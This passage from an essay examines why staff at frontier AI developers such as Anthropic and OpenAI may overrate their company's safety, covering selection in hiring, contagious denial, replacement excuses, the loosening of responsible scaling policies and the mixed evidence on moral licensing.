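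The size of the effect at a company is hard to estimate. Debaters argue for a side for about an hour and may get the opposite one in the next round, whereas a company's head of policy argues for the same side for years. The longer time could make the effect much larger, or the effect could level off after the first week. People who take such jobs also usually believed in the company already, so their enthusiasm doesn't show that the job had an effect.

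A company could use the same effect. Before deciding whether to trust OpenAI to keep an agreement, Anthropic could choose half a team by lot to prepare OpenAI's case. Those people would probably become biased too, but the decision-makers would at least hear from someone biased the other way.

### When everyone else looks away

In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou modeled how denial can spread through an organization even if nobody punishes doubters. In his model, people work on a shared project and receive news about how it is going. When the news is bad, each person can accept it or find a way to ignore it. Ignoring it spares them the dread of waiting for the bad outcome but leads to worse decisions.

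A simplified example with invented numbers shows why each person's choice depends on everyone else's. Ten colleagues receive evidence that their project is harmful. Anyone who accepts the evidence stops working on the project, while anyone who ignores it carries on and does 2 points of harm to each of the ten, including themselves. A person who accepts the evidence also dreads the harm the others will do, and the dread is a quarter as bad as the harm itself.

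| How many of the other nine ignore the evidence | Dread from accepting it | Extra harm to oneself from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 2 |

(The harm that the others do is the same whichever way the person chooses, so the table leaves it out.)

Facing the facts is better for each person if everyone else does so, because there is then nothing to dread, but if everyone else is in denial, the truth is so unpleasant that ignoring it is better. The same ten people with the same evidence could therefore all stop and suffer nothing, or all carry on and suffer 20 points each. Nobody could do better in either case by changing their mind alone.

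Bénabou called this contagious denial "mutually assured delusion". It occurs only if other people's denial does harm. If the project is useful but pays its workers less than they hope, overoptimistic colleagues work harder than they should. A realist on the team benefits from their extra work and has less reason to deny the facts. Bénabou also found that denial in a hierarchy tends to spread from the top down, because a boss's mistakes hurt the staff more than the staff's mistakes hurt the boss.

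A frontier developer looks like the contagious case. If the company is making a catastrophe more likely, one researcher who realizes it can do little to stop the others and has much to fear.

But many of these researchers aren't in denial about the danger. Coxon said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, replied that he and others there do worry about this. He put the chance at over 10 percent within the next decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If there is denial at Anthropic, it must be about whether the company makes the danger worse. A 10 percent chance of extinction is much easier to live with if you think your work is reducing it.

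Bénabou's model proves that denial can spread in this way, but not that it has done so at any AI company. An experiment could test the model's prediction that staff will be more willing to accept bad news about their company if they first learn that their colleagues would act on it.

### Who joins and who leaves

Loyalty, self-persuasion and denial change what people believe, but a company can also end up with a biased staff without changing anyone's beliefs. The LessWrong forum post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* gives a toy example. An AI company must either do something that has a 10 percent chance of destroying the world or certainly lose 20 percent of its market share. Nobody knows that the risk is 10 percent, and people's guesses vary at random. If the company hires only people who think the risk is low enough to accept, all its employees will sincerely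 favor taking it.

Selection could produce the error in the opening example, in which the break-even level of r_own is 15 percent, the true figure is 16, and the staff believe it is 10. Suppose that well-informed people's estimates are spread evenly from 5 to 27 percent, so that their average is the correct 16. More than half of them estimate 15 percent or more. They think that the company does more harm than good and should stop, so they turn down its job offers. The people who accept have an average estimate of 10 percent.

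The agreement of hundreds of clever colleagues should not reassure an employee of this company, because most people who disagreed would have gone elsewhere. The employee would learn more by asking people who turned the company down.

Founders are selected in a similar way. In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several people each judge whether something is worth doing and any of them can do it alone. Whoever goes ahead is likely to be the person who most overestimates its value. The people who founded AI labs were probably among the most optimistic of those who wondered whether the world needed another one.

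The post describes other ways a company can ignore what its staff would want. People who object may expect the company to replace them with someone who won't, so objecting seems pointless unless others join in. Seeing the risk may require three facts, each known to a different team, and the teams may never share them. The company may also promote people and fund teams according to how much they help the business. The post presents these mechanisms, which nobody has to plan, as proof that a company can be irresponsible even when its people are decent, and leaves open how much each matters in practice.

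A commenter called leogao, who writes as an OpenAI employee, described selective hiring as "very real", because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and many who care a lot find the work stressful and leave. Secrecy between teams seemed much less important to leogao. So did firing, since leogao knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such worries, and the circumstances were complicated. Leogao also guessed that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff don't take the risk of extinction seriously.

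Money didn't seem to explain the motives of many senior people. Leogao thought they wanted to achieve something great in machine learning or be part of something important. None of the remedies for equity would address this motive, because a researcher who has sold every share would still have to give up the most exciting work of their life if the company paused.

If leogao is right, OpenAI and Anthropic select for different beliefs. Many people are comfortable working at OpenAI because they don't think AI will kill everyone. Anthropic attracts people who think it might, provided they also think that Anthropic makes it less likely. Hubinger's estimate of over 10 percent therefore isn't evidence against selection at Anthropic, because the people missing there are those who agree with him about the danger but think the company adds to it.

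### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh was one of Anthropic's believers and later left the company. Zarkesh's open letter to former colleagues, published on November 26, 2026, and updated on December 1, concerns the belief that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. Some press coverage, including *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026), presented the letter as a criticism of a stronger and less plausible belief, that only Anthropic can build AI safely.

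Anyone who believes this has "a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead", and can then justify giving up some safety to stay there. Zarkesh thinks this explains why Anthropic, which once planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, later came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong a case the company needed before it would risk falling behind.

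The letter is also consistent with Leach's research. Zarkesh writes that people whose identities are "so deeply rooted in altruism" find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh found this possibility harder to dismiss as competitors came to share more of Anthropic's concerns about AI. Being surrounded by intelligent, well-meaning people with the same biases made those biases hard to notice.

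Zarkesh spent much of the next three months in hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, and came away more critical of Anthropic. Talking to outsiders is a good way to escape one selection effect, but it may introduce another, because people who want to talk to someone who has just quit Anthropic are probably more critical of the company than average.

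The most practical worry in the letter is about negotiating a slowdown. Any agreement between the labs would involve judgment calls, so it would require some mutual trust. In November, OpenAI decided to publish its pretraining losses, which show how well its base models predict text. Zarkesh calls this decision "a true olive branch", while accepting that OpenAI might favor limits based on this measure because they suit it. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic will find it hard to trust a competitor, or to tell its own good objections to a scheme from its self-interested ones.

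Too much distrust could do great harm. Suppose the chance of disaster is 19 percent without an agreement. An agreement lowers it to 10 percent if OpenAI complies and raises it to 25 percent if OpenAI cheats. Anthropic should sign if it thinks OpenAI is more than 40 percent likely to comply. If the true chance of compliance is 60 percent, signing would cut the risk to 16 percent. But if Anthropic's staff think that chance is only 35 percent, they will refuse and believe they are being careful.

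Zarkesh doesn't want Anthropic to close. The letter praises the company for bringing in outside evaluators and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work, and says that Anthropic could do a lot of good if it questioned some of its founding beliefs. According to Faisal, Zarkesh wants Amodei and Altman to speak to each other directly, and Anthropic declined to comment on the letter.

### Selecting people who care

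The selection that gives Anthropic a staff who think well of the company may also make them right. If careful people prefer to work at Anthropic, it will have more of them, which could well lower r_own. Coxon, for example, had moved there from OpenAI partly because of Anthropic's reputation for taking safety more seriously, CTech reported.

But when careful people leave OpenAI for Anthropic, OpenAI becomes less careful. Suppose r_rival is 20 percent today but would be 18 percent if those people had stayed. Two points of the ten-point advantage in the opening example would then come from making the rival worse. Anthropic's staff could measure the gap between the companies correctly and still take too much credit for it.

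Dissent at these companies is also easy to find. *Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of research on very loyal employees, notes that people whose identity depends almost entirely on their organization may suppress their disagreements with it. Hubinger and Carlsmith don't fit that description, since both have published alarming views while working at Anthropic. Carlsmith wasn't sure that Anthropic was the best place to work, and joined partly to get "more direct data" on the question. In one week of February 2026, senior staff left OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, some of them with public warnings, according to Tech Brew (2026). One of those who left, Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, wrote that he constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most".

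All this counts against the idea that nobody inside can see or mention the problem. But resignations are less reassuring than open disagreement among people who stay, because each resignation removes a doubter from the company. Zarkesh says that not many people leave Anthropic. That may be because the company gives its staff little reason for doubt, or because most of the doubters never applied.

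Anthropic could find out how much of its staff's confidence comes from selection by asking all candidates to estimate r_own before they get an offer, then asking again every year, both those who accepted and those who declined. Selection would produce a gap between the two groups' first estimates. Loyalty or self-persuasion would widen that gap over the years, even when both groups saw the same evidence. The records would also show whether people who quit had been more worried than their colleagues all along or had lost confidence on the job, as Zarkesh did.

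## How comparison with worse rivals loosens moral restraint

Someone who is sure that a rival would do a dangerous thing worse may stop asking whether anyone should do it at all. Even if they are right about the rival, the comparison can lower the standard they apply to themselves, and they may not notice.

### Moral, competent and deserving

Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji (2005), in *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest*, used the idea of bounded ethicality to explain why decent people overlook their own conflicts of interest. They argued that people see themselves as moral, competent and deserving. Someone with these qualities would be immune to such conflicts, because a moral person resists temptation, a competent one judges well in spite of it, and a deserving one has earned whatever they gain. People who believe they have these qualities therefore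 see no need to guard against conflicts of interest.

In 2000, Joseph Berardino of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen assured US regulators that auditors' professionalism and objectivity would keep their work honest. In the view of Chugh and colleagues, the regulators did too little. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the scandal over its audits of Enron.

Flattering beliefs last longest when they are hard to disprove. Chugh and colleagues note that it is easier to keep believing you are more honest than other people than to keep believing you are better at tennis. Losing matches gives tennis players evidence of their ability, but hardly anyone learns how honest they are compared with others.

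In a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Ann Tenbrunsel, negotiators who could win $100 deceived their opponents more, and expected more deception from them, than negotiators who could win $1. If the same is true of AI companies, their staff will trust competitors less as the industry gets richer, even if those competitors behave no worse.

Chugh and colleagues built their theory largely from other people's experiments. Some of their evidence comes from tests of split-second mental associations, and later research found that such tests predict behavior only weakly. But the double standard they describe also appears in simpler studies. In one, described in Harvard Magazine's excerpt from *Blind Spots*, people who had divided something unfairly found their own action less objectionable than did people who had watched someone else do the same.

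### When the moral question disappears

In 2004, Tenbrunsel and David Messick described ethical fading, in which a person stops seeing a decision as a moral one. The person keeps their principles but doesn't apply them, because they see a business, legal or technical question instead. Ethical Systems' *Bounded Ethicality* (2020) gives the example of a senior executive who fails to see that a "business" decision is an ethical one.

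The leaders of an AI lab might begin by asking whether to train a system that could kill everyone, and decide that they must because a worse lab would otherwise do it. From then on, competition raises practical questions, such as how many chips to buy, whom to hire and how soon to release the next model. Anyone who brings up the original question seems to be reopening a settled matter. Even if the original answer was right, it depended on facts about the company and its rivals, and those facts can change while everyone is busy with the practical questions.

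A weak penalty can make people more likely to lose sight of the ethical side of a decision. In experiments that Tenbrunsel and Messick published in 1999, people played managers in a polluting industry whose members had agreed to cut emissions. Those who faced a small penalty for cheating cheated more than those who faced none, and were more likely to think of the choice as a business decision.

The psychologist Albert Bandura listed eight ways in which people stop their consciences from interfering. One is advantageous comparison, in which they compare their own conduct with something worse. Unlike moral licensing, this requires no good deeds. In the 1990s, Bandura and several colleagues asked Italian schoolchildren whether they agreed, for example, that damaging some property is no big deal when others are beating people up. Children who agreed with more of the questionnaire's statements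 tended to be more aggressive, but the questionnaire covered all eight ways together, so the result can't show what comparison does by itself.

Bandura observed that people who justify violence by comparison often add that peaceful methods won't work and that their own violence will prevent more suffering than it causes. The lesser-evil argument for building AI has the same two steps. But a police officer who shoots a gunman reasons the same way, so this reasoning doesn't prove that anyone is fooling themselves.

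A worse act can excuse a lesser one only if the lesser act takes its place. A thief who steals $100 can't excuse himself by pointing to someone who stole $1,000, unless his theft somehow prevented the larger one. In the opening example, *s* is 0.2, so the company takes the rival's place in only a fifth of possible futures, but its staff can feel superior to the rival whether or not it does.

### Killing mice in groups

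In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested the replacement excuse by offering people in Bonn money to let a mouse die. After watching a video of mice dying in gas, 124 of the participants each decided alone between €10 and the life of one healthy young mouse, and 46.0 percent took the money.

Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Anyone who agreed to the killing got €10, but if even one member agreed, all eight mice died. In these groups, 58.6 percent took the money and every mouse died. (Laboratories had bred the mice and would have gassed them anyway, so the experiment saved many of them. Participants learned this only afterward.)

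A group member who refused the money had little chance of saving the mice. Even if the other seven had behaved like the people who decided alone, the chance that all of them would refuse was 0.54⁷, or about 1.3 percent. Members who thought they were less likely to make a difference were more likely to take the money. Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9 percent would have taken it if each had decided alone about all eight mice. But about 18 percent of those who were certain that refusing would not save any mice still refused.

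The researchers repeated the experiment with a choice between €10 for oneself and a €15 donation to help children with cancer. Among people deciding alone, 39.7 percent took the €10. In groups, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's €120 donation, 58.3 percent did. After the groups learned that someone had destroyed the donation, they got an unexpected second round, and the selfish share rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while it barely changed among people deciding alone.

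A third version of the experiment is closer to the situation of AI companies, which can often see what their competitors have already done. Members of each group chose one after another, knowing the earlier choices. Of those who went first, 43.3 percent took the money, about the same as people deciding alone. But once anyone had destroyed the donation, nearly everyone after them took the money too, and the donation survived in only 2 of the 30 groups. In the second round, 76.7 percent of those who went first took the money. By analogy, the first AI company to drop a precaution may weaken restraint more than the companies that follow.

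Participants don't seem to have twisted the facts to suit themselves. They overestimated their chance of making a difference, which made their excuse look weaker than it was, and uninvolved observers made similar estimates. The mice died mostly because people responded to a real feature of their situation, the low chance that one person's choice would matter. So an AI researcher who says that others would go ahead anyway may be describing the situation accurately while helping to create it.

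The experiments test only the first premise of the lesser-evil argument. The mice died the same way no matter who agreed to it, and a second person's agreement did no extra harm. In the formula's terms, r_own equaled r_rival and *a* was zero. By contrast, an AI company claims to do the job more safely than its replacement would, and its participation may speed up everyone else.

Politicians and farmers make arguments closer to those of the AI companies. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, opposed a motion to stop selling arms to Saudi Arabia, saying that other Western countries would happily take over the trade with "nothing like the same compunctions or criteria or respect for humanitarian law". Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) report that farmers defend keeping animals in cages by saying that the country would otherwise import cheaper and less humane meat. Falk and colleagues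 suspect that such claims are often just excuses. Claiming to act better than a rival would probably makes the excuse more tempting, because it presents someone who profits from harm as reducing it, but Falk and colleagues' experiments can't show how much more tempting.

### Whether a social norm can hold

When everyone agrees that an act is wrong, people may resist the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) describes a series of experiments in which someone else might take a selfish option if the participant turned it down. A 2017 working-paper version reported that participants didn't use the excuse if a social norm condemned the selfish act. Where no norm existed, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place.

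*Social Norms and the Replacement Logic* (Bartling, 2015) proposes that people behave as if they care about not doing wrong themselves when there is a clear norm. Without one, they care about the outcome, which they can't control if somebody else is ready to step in. The published article is more cautious than the earlier versions, and concludes only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing.

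In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman found that most people accepted a norm and then broke it. Of 1,022 participants, 841 said it was socially inappropriate to take €1 for oneself instead of giving €1.50 to the children's charity UNICEF. Participants also traded in markets with five buyers and five sellers, where every trade canceled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines.

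In one market, each person could trade only once, so people who held back could reduce the number of trades. In another, traders were fully replaceable because any one of them could serve the entire market, so holding back achieved almost nothing. In this second market, 83 percent of traders attempted trades that earned tiny profits and did comparatively large harm, compared with 16 percent in the first. Participants in both markets thought trading was about equally inappropriate.

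The same thing happened in groups of people with middling moral preferences, so a few callous traders weren't to blame. Participants traded more when the researchers led them to expect more trading from others.

The studies may disagree because they put people under different pressures. Ziegler's traders competed in real time over many small deals. Repetition alone can weaken moral restraint. When Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reran an earlier mouse experiment that seemed to show markets corrupting people, they found that repeated play explained the result. But Ziegler and colleagues also had people make repeated decisions outside a market, and those people showed more restraint than the traders. Being replaceable therefore seems to have an effect apart from repetition.

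Hearing the excuse that something will happen anyway may be enough to make some people use it. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) asked about 2,400 Germans to choose between products, with a real chance that a choice would bring them money or pay for cutting carbon emissions. One choice was between a flight from Munich to Paris and a more expensive train. Some participants read that the flight would leave anyway and that someone else might take it if they didn't. They chose the flight 5.5 percentage points more often than people who read nothing extra, and they thought flying was more common. The excuse had no clear effect on whether people bought apples from New Zealand. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that company leaders who keep telling staff that others will build AI anyway could weaken the staff's scruples without giving them new evidence.

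AI developers have no settled norm about how much risk to the public is too much. Some of their staff think nobody should build a system with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, while others think a careful company has a duty to build it first. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, the excuse is strongest when there is no such norm. If Ziegler and colleagues are right, a shared norm wouldn't be enough as long as each company could be replaced, and the companies would need a rule that bound them all at once.

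AI companies came close to writing down a norm of restraint in May 2024, when sixteen of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. The promise had no exception for companies whose rivals carried on.

### Small steps

A norm can also weaken gradually. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, ran four laboratory studies in which participants monitored other people's work. In one task, participants approved or rejected someone's estimates of the money in a series of jars, knowing that the estimator earned more for high figures. They were less likely to object when the estimates became dishonest gradually than when the estimates jumped suddenly.

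*When misconduct goes unnoticed* warrants some caution because Harvard revoked co-author Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025, after an investigation concluded that she had manipulated data in other papers. She denies this. Many Co-Authors, a project that records who handled the data in her joint work, lists this paper, but a listing isn't evidence of a problem.

Separate research on people who cheat supports the same conclusion. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, participants thought they were scoring their own work in private, but hidden codes let the researchers check. Participants cheated at twice the rate of the others when their opportunities to cheat started small and grew.

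Tenbrunsel and Messick had suggested that this happens because a practice seems acceptable if it is almost the same as one accepted the year before. Suppose that reviewers at the company in the opening example approve any change that adds no more than two percentage points to r_own. Three two-point increases would take r_own from 10 percent to 16 without any reviewer objecting, even though the company's participation begins to make the world more dangerous at 15 percent.

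### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. That version already had an exception for extreme emergencies, and later policies, including competitors' policies, gave more weight to rivals' conduct.

| Policy | When rivals matter | What the company may do |
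|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, is about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions after consulting governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while admitting the overall risk and pressing the US government to regulate |
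| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Decide not to adopt its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, after confirming that the risks have changed and announcing the adjustment |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic doesn't think it leads the race | Continue without a promise to delay, while matching or exceeding rivals' safety efforts |

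The February 2026 revision went furthest, dropping Anthropic's promise to pause regardless of what others did. Anthropic now promises to delay development if it leads the race and thinks there is a significant risk of catastrophe. Many of the strictest safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry, though Anthropic kept some as promises. It also added duties, including regular public reports on its models' risks.

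Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, but it also gave several other reasons. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had not regulated as the company had hoped, and it thought no single company could achieve some of the strongest protections, such as security against the most capable states. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

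Critics thought Anthropic was abandoning its best-known promise just as keeping it was about to become expensive. The Center for AI Safety later cited the change in its case against the company. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had read an early draft. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without any single moment that caused alarm.

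Among the later clauses, OpenAI's requires the strongest evidence. It applies only if a rival has released something dangerous, which outsiders can often check, and OpenAI promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and not to add meaningfully to the overall risk. Google DeepMind's clause is the loosest. The company describes its protections as recommendations for the industry and argues that they would work only if all relevant developers adopted them. That may be true of security, since thieves can steal a dangerous model from whichever company protects it least, but the argument also gives every company a reason to wait for the others.

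Anthropic's new promise to delay depends on its own judgment of whether it is ahead. A company that wants to keep going can avoid the delay by believing that a competitor is close behind or in front. If Anthropic followed Musk's old advice to overestimate competitors, the promise would have almost no effect.

Promising to match rivals' safety is also risky if companies think too badly of each other. Suppose two companies each start with a 10 percent risk of disaster, each allows itself as much risk as it thinks the other is taking, and each overestimates the other's risk by two points. The first believes the second is at 12 percent, so it lets its own risk rise to 12. The second then believes the first is at 14 and rises to 14, which the first takes to be 16. Both sincerely keep their promise to be no worse than the other, but the danger grows at every step. A promise to be safer than the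 rival, like OpenAI's, would stop this only if the margin of caution were at least as large as the error.

### Telling revision from erosion

A company shouldn't keep a promise forever if it turns out to rest on a mistake. If pausing alone really would let a more dangerous rival take the lead, then the company was right to drop its promise to pause. It therefore matters how outsiders could tell a reasoned revision from a gradual loosening of standards.

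The best evidence would be a condition that the company wrote down before it wanted to change course. Anthropic had one in its 2024 policy, under which lower safeguards might be justified if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. If Anthropic had identified such a developer in 2026 and shown that it had passed the threshold, the company would have been following its own rule. Instead, its case relied mainly on the general pace of competition, the lack of regulation and the difficulty of the safeguards. These may be good reasons, but almost any developer could give them at almost any time.

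If rivals' recklessness is a reason for a company to loosen its safeguards and not just an excuse, the company should also tighten them when rivals improve. It could say in advance which improvements would make it restore the promise to pause. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is ahead partly works this way, since its duty becomes stricter as its lead grows.

Reviewers could guard against gradual loosening by comparing each new policy with the original instead of the previous version. The 2023 exception required a clearly bad actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. By October 2024, a careless competitor was enough. The October 2024 change was made in a footnote and drew little attention, so it fits Gino and Bazerman's account better than the February 2026 revision does, which was large, public and immediately controversial.

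Anthropic could also check its staff for a double standard. It could show half of them a proposed clause under Anthropic's name and the other half the same clause under OpenAI's, then ask both groups whether a responsible company would write it. If far more people approved of the clause under Anthropic's name, some of that approval would be due to the name.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a stricter security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, about a week before releasing its first model under that standard. Such timing is harder to interpret, because a company may relax rules just before they take effect either to avoid them or because its engineers have only then found out which ones they can't meet. The company's record over time should help distinguish the two. Engineers who are learning should sometimes discover that a rule is too weak and strengthen it even when this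 hurts the company, while a company that is only escaping its rules would nearly always relax them.

Zarkesh credits Anthropic with delaying its next big training run. The delay came after the company had dropped its promise to pause, which is some evidence that its restraint didn't depend on the promise. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic disclosed how long the delay lasted, what it cost, and whether the company believed at the time that a rival was about to overtake it.

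## Whether good conduct licenses later risk-taking

A company's staff might approve a doubtful release more readily after a delay like the one Zarkesh credits to Anthropic, because they see themselves as having already shown restraint. This would be moral licensing, in which people excuse themselves by their own good deeds rather than by a rival's bad ones. The evidence for it is much weaker than its fame suggests, because many of the best-known experiments haven't held up when other researchers repeated them.

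### Credit and credentials

Psychologists have proposed two ways in which a good deed could free someone to do something questionable. One is moral credit, which *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares to money in the bank. People feel that the good they have done offsets a bad act, though they still see the act as bad. The other is a moral credential, which makes the later act look innocent. The paper cites an observation that restaurant staff were more likely to turn away a Black couple for breaking the dress code if they had already turned away a White couple, presumably because they were then confident that the decision wouldn't look racist.

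Suppose a manager at an AI company wants to release a model after cutting its safety tests short. A manager who relies on credit thinks the release is slightly reckless, but that one lapse is excusable in a company that has done so much for safety. A manager who relies on a credential thinks that a company with so many safety researchers wouldn't do anything reckless, so the tests must have been long enough. Credit runs out, so the manager relying on it should hesitate over a second lapse, whereas the manager relying on a credential didn't notice the first.

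### Hiring for a cement company

Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*, ran the experiments that started this research. In one, participants said whether they agreed with five statements about women. Some read blatantly sexist versions, for example that most women are better off at home with the children, while others read milder versions about "some women". Everyone then said whether a job negotiating with builders for a cement company suited a man or a woman better. Men who had the chance to reject the blatant statements favored a man for the job more than men who read the milder ones, by 0.87 standard deviations. Among women, the difference was 0.10.

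In another, Princeton students chose one of five applicants for a consulting job. The best applicant was a White woman, a Black man or a White man, depending on the group, and the other four were always White men. Students whose best applicant was the woman later leaned more toward a man for the cement job. Those whose best applicant was Black leaned more toward a White person for a job in a workplace hostile to Black people. (Choosing the best candidate may say little about a person's views on race or sex, as a reviewer of Xiao and colleagues' work pointed out.)

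In a third experiment, licensing occurred even when the audience for the later opinion didn't know about the earlier good behavior. This suggests that people were reassuring themselves and not just relying on a good reputation.

### The effect shrinks

In 2015, Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg combined 91 studies of licensing with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. If behavior follows a bell curve, about 62 percent of people who had just done something good would then behave worse than the average person in the comparison group, rather than the 50 percent expected without licensing. But published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggested that studies finding no effect had often gone unpublished.

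Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for the missing studies, using a slightly larger collection from 2017. After they removed errors and duplicates, the average effect was 0.27. Small, imprecise studies tend to report bigger effects when those with weak results go unpublished, so one correction extrapolates to what a perfectly precise study would find. It gave −0.05, or no licensing. The other correction estimates how much less likely a study is to be published if its result isn't statistically significant, and gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought −0.05 might be too low and 0.18 too high.

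Large replications also found weaker evidence of licensing than the original studies. A project involving many laboratories repeated the experiment on sexist statements with over 3,000 people and found an effect of 0.15. Xiao and colleagues published their plan before repeating the experiment on job applicants with 932 Americans. Having a Black best applicant made almost no difference to later choices. Participants whose best applicant was a woman favored men less for the cement job, which is the opposite of licensing.

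Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, drew studies at random from the literature, to avoid favoring any they already doubted, and repeated them online with two and a half times as many participants. Of the original findings, 73 percent had shown licensing. In the replications, 8 percent did, 20 percent showed the opposite and 72 percent showed no clear effect. Many of the original studies were too small to be reliable. The typical one had only a 59 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported.

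### Whether anyone is watching

These failures may have occurred because people license themselves mainly in front of others. Rotella and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, sorted experiments by whether anyone could see what the participants did. After correcting for publication bias, they found an effect of 0.51 when someone was clearly watching and about zero otherwise. They suggest that keeping a good reputation takes less effort than earning one, so a person who has one can relax a little. Donnelly and colleagues ran all their replications online, where participants are usually alone, so they could have missed such an effect.

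The figure of 0.51 comes from only 11 results and 546 people, and the data are consistent with values from 0 to 0.79. The experiments in which participants were watched may also have differed from the others in other ways. Monin and Miller's third experiment doesn't fit the explanation well, since the audience knew nothing of the participants' good behavior. Xiao and colleagues found no sign that credentials had more effect on people who cared more about their reputations, although a personality trait isn't the same as having someone in the room.

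If Rotella and colleagues are right, licensing is likely at a frontier developer, because journalists, officials and competitors all watch what it does. But the observers in the experiments were mostly strangers who saw one good act and one doubtful one, whereas critics who have followed Anthropic for years can compare a release with the company's old promises.

### Charity and misconduct at work

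List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, tested licensing on people doing paid work. They hired over 1,500 workers and told only some of them about the employer's charitable giving. (They recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, according to Chicago Booth.) When the charity was part of the job, 24 percent more workers shirked. For example, if 25 in 100 workers would have shirked without the charity, 31 would shirk with it.

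Because the economists controlled who heard about the charity, they could tell that hearing about it caused the extra shirking. The pattern fit moral licensing, though workers might also have assumed that a generous employer would be lenient. Most staff at an AI company are in a similar position, since they don't do safety research themselves but can take pride in an employer that does. However, the workers cheated their employer, while a researcher who skips a safety test puts the public at risk and may believe that skipping it helps the company.

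Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, found the opposite effect when they surveyed full-time American workers. An employer's good works made workers say they would be less willing to lie to it, apparently because they would feel worse about doing so. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than the behavior List and Momeni observed, but the two results show that a good employer could inspire either reaction.

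Ormiston and Wong's *License to Ill* (2013) studied whole companies, which seems closer to the case of an AI developer. It found that firms from the 2002 Fortune 500 list with a stronger record of social responsibility were more likely to behave irresponsibly later. The tendency was stronger where the chief executive tried to project a moral image, according to Nealon's report for the University of California.

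This design is weaker than List and Momeni's because the companies chose their own good works. A company may give to charity because its managers expect a scandal and want goodwill ready, in which case the coming misconduct causes the charity. A large company may do more of everything, good and bad. A company with a famously moral chief executive may attract reporters who uncover misconduct they would have missed elsewhere. Researchers can adjust for size and industry, but they can't easily adjust for what the managers knew.

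Single cases are weaker evidence still. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* cites Enron, whose chief executive Kenneth Lay was a leading philanthropist, and Volkswagen, which advertised its efforts to build greener cars before the emissions scandal. Generous companies that stayed honest are harder to recall. Volkswagen's good deed was also part of the fraud, because its green image depended partly on the cars that cheated in emissions tests.

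### Living up to a good deed

People who have acted well may also want to continue acting well. Psychologists call this moral consistency, and their explanation is that people infer what kind of person they are from what they have done. In a 1979 study, people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. An engineer who once held back a model because of a worrying test result might likewise come to think of herself as someone who holds models back.

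*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combined both kinds of research. Across 217 results from over 31,000 people, the average effect of a good deed on later conduct was close to zero. Consistency was reliable in studies like the blood drive, where a small request for help came before a larger one. Licensing was reliable only when the later act was actively bad, such as cheating or discriminating (an effect of 0.25), not when it meant doing less good. Releasing a dangerous model is actively bad, so this result makes licensing at an AI company more plausible than the overall average does.

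Researchers have suggested several factors that may determine whether good conduct has a licensing effect. Donnelly and colleagues list the first four in the table, and the last comes from Rotella and colleagues.

| | Thought to favor licensing | Thought to favor consistency | Safety work at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the good deed | Little or none | High | High for the company, none for most of its staff |
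| How people think of it | As a particular act | As part of their character | "We published the paper" or "we are the careful ones" |
| When it happened | Recently | Long ago | Both, at a company that keeps publishing |
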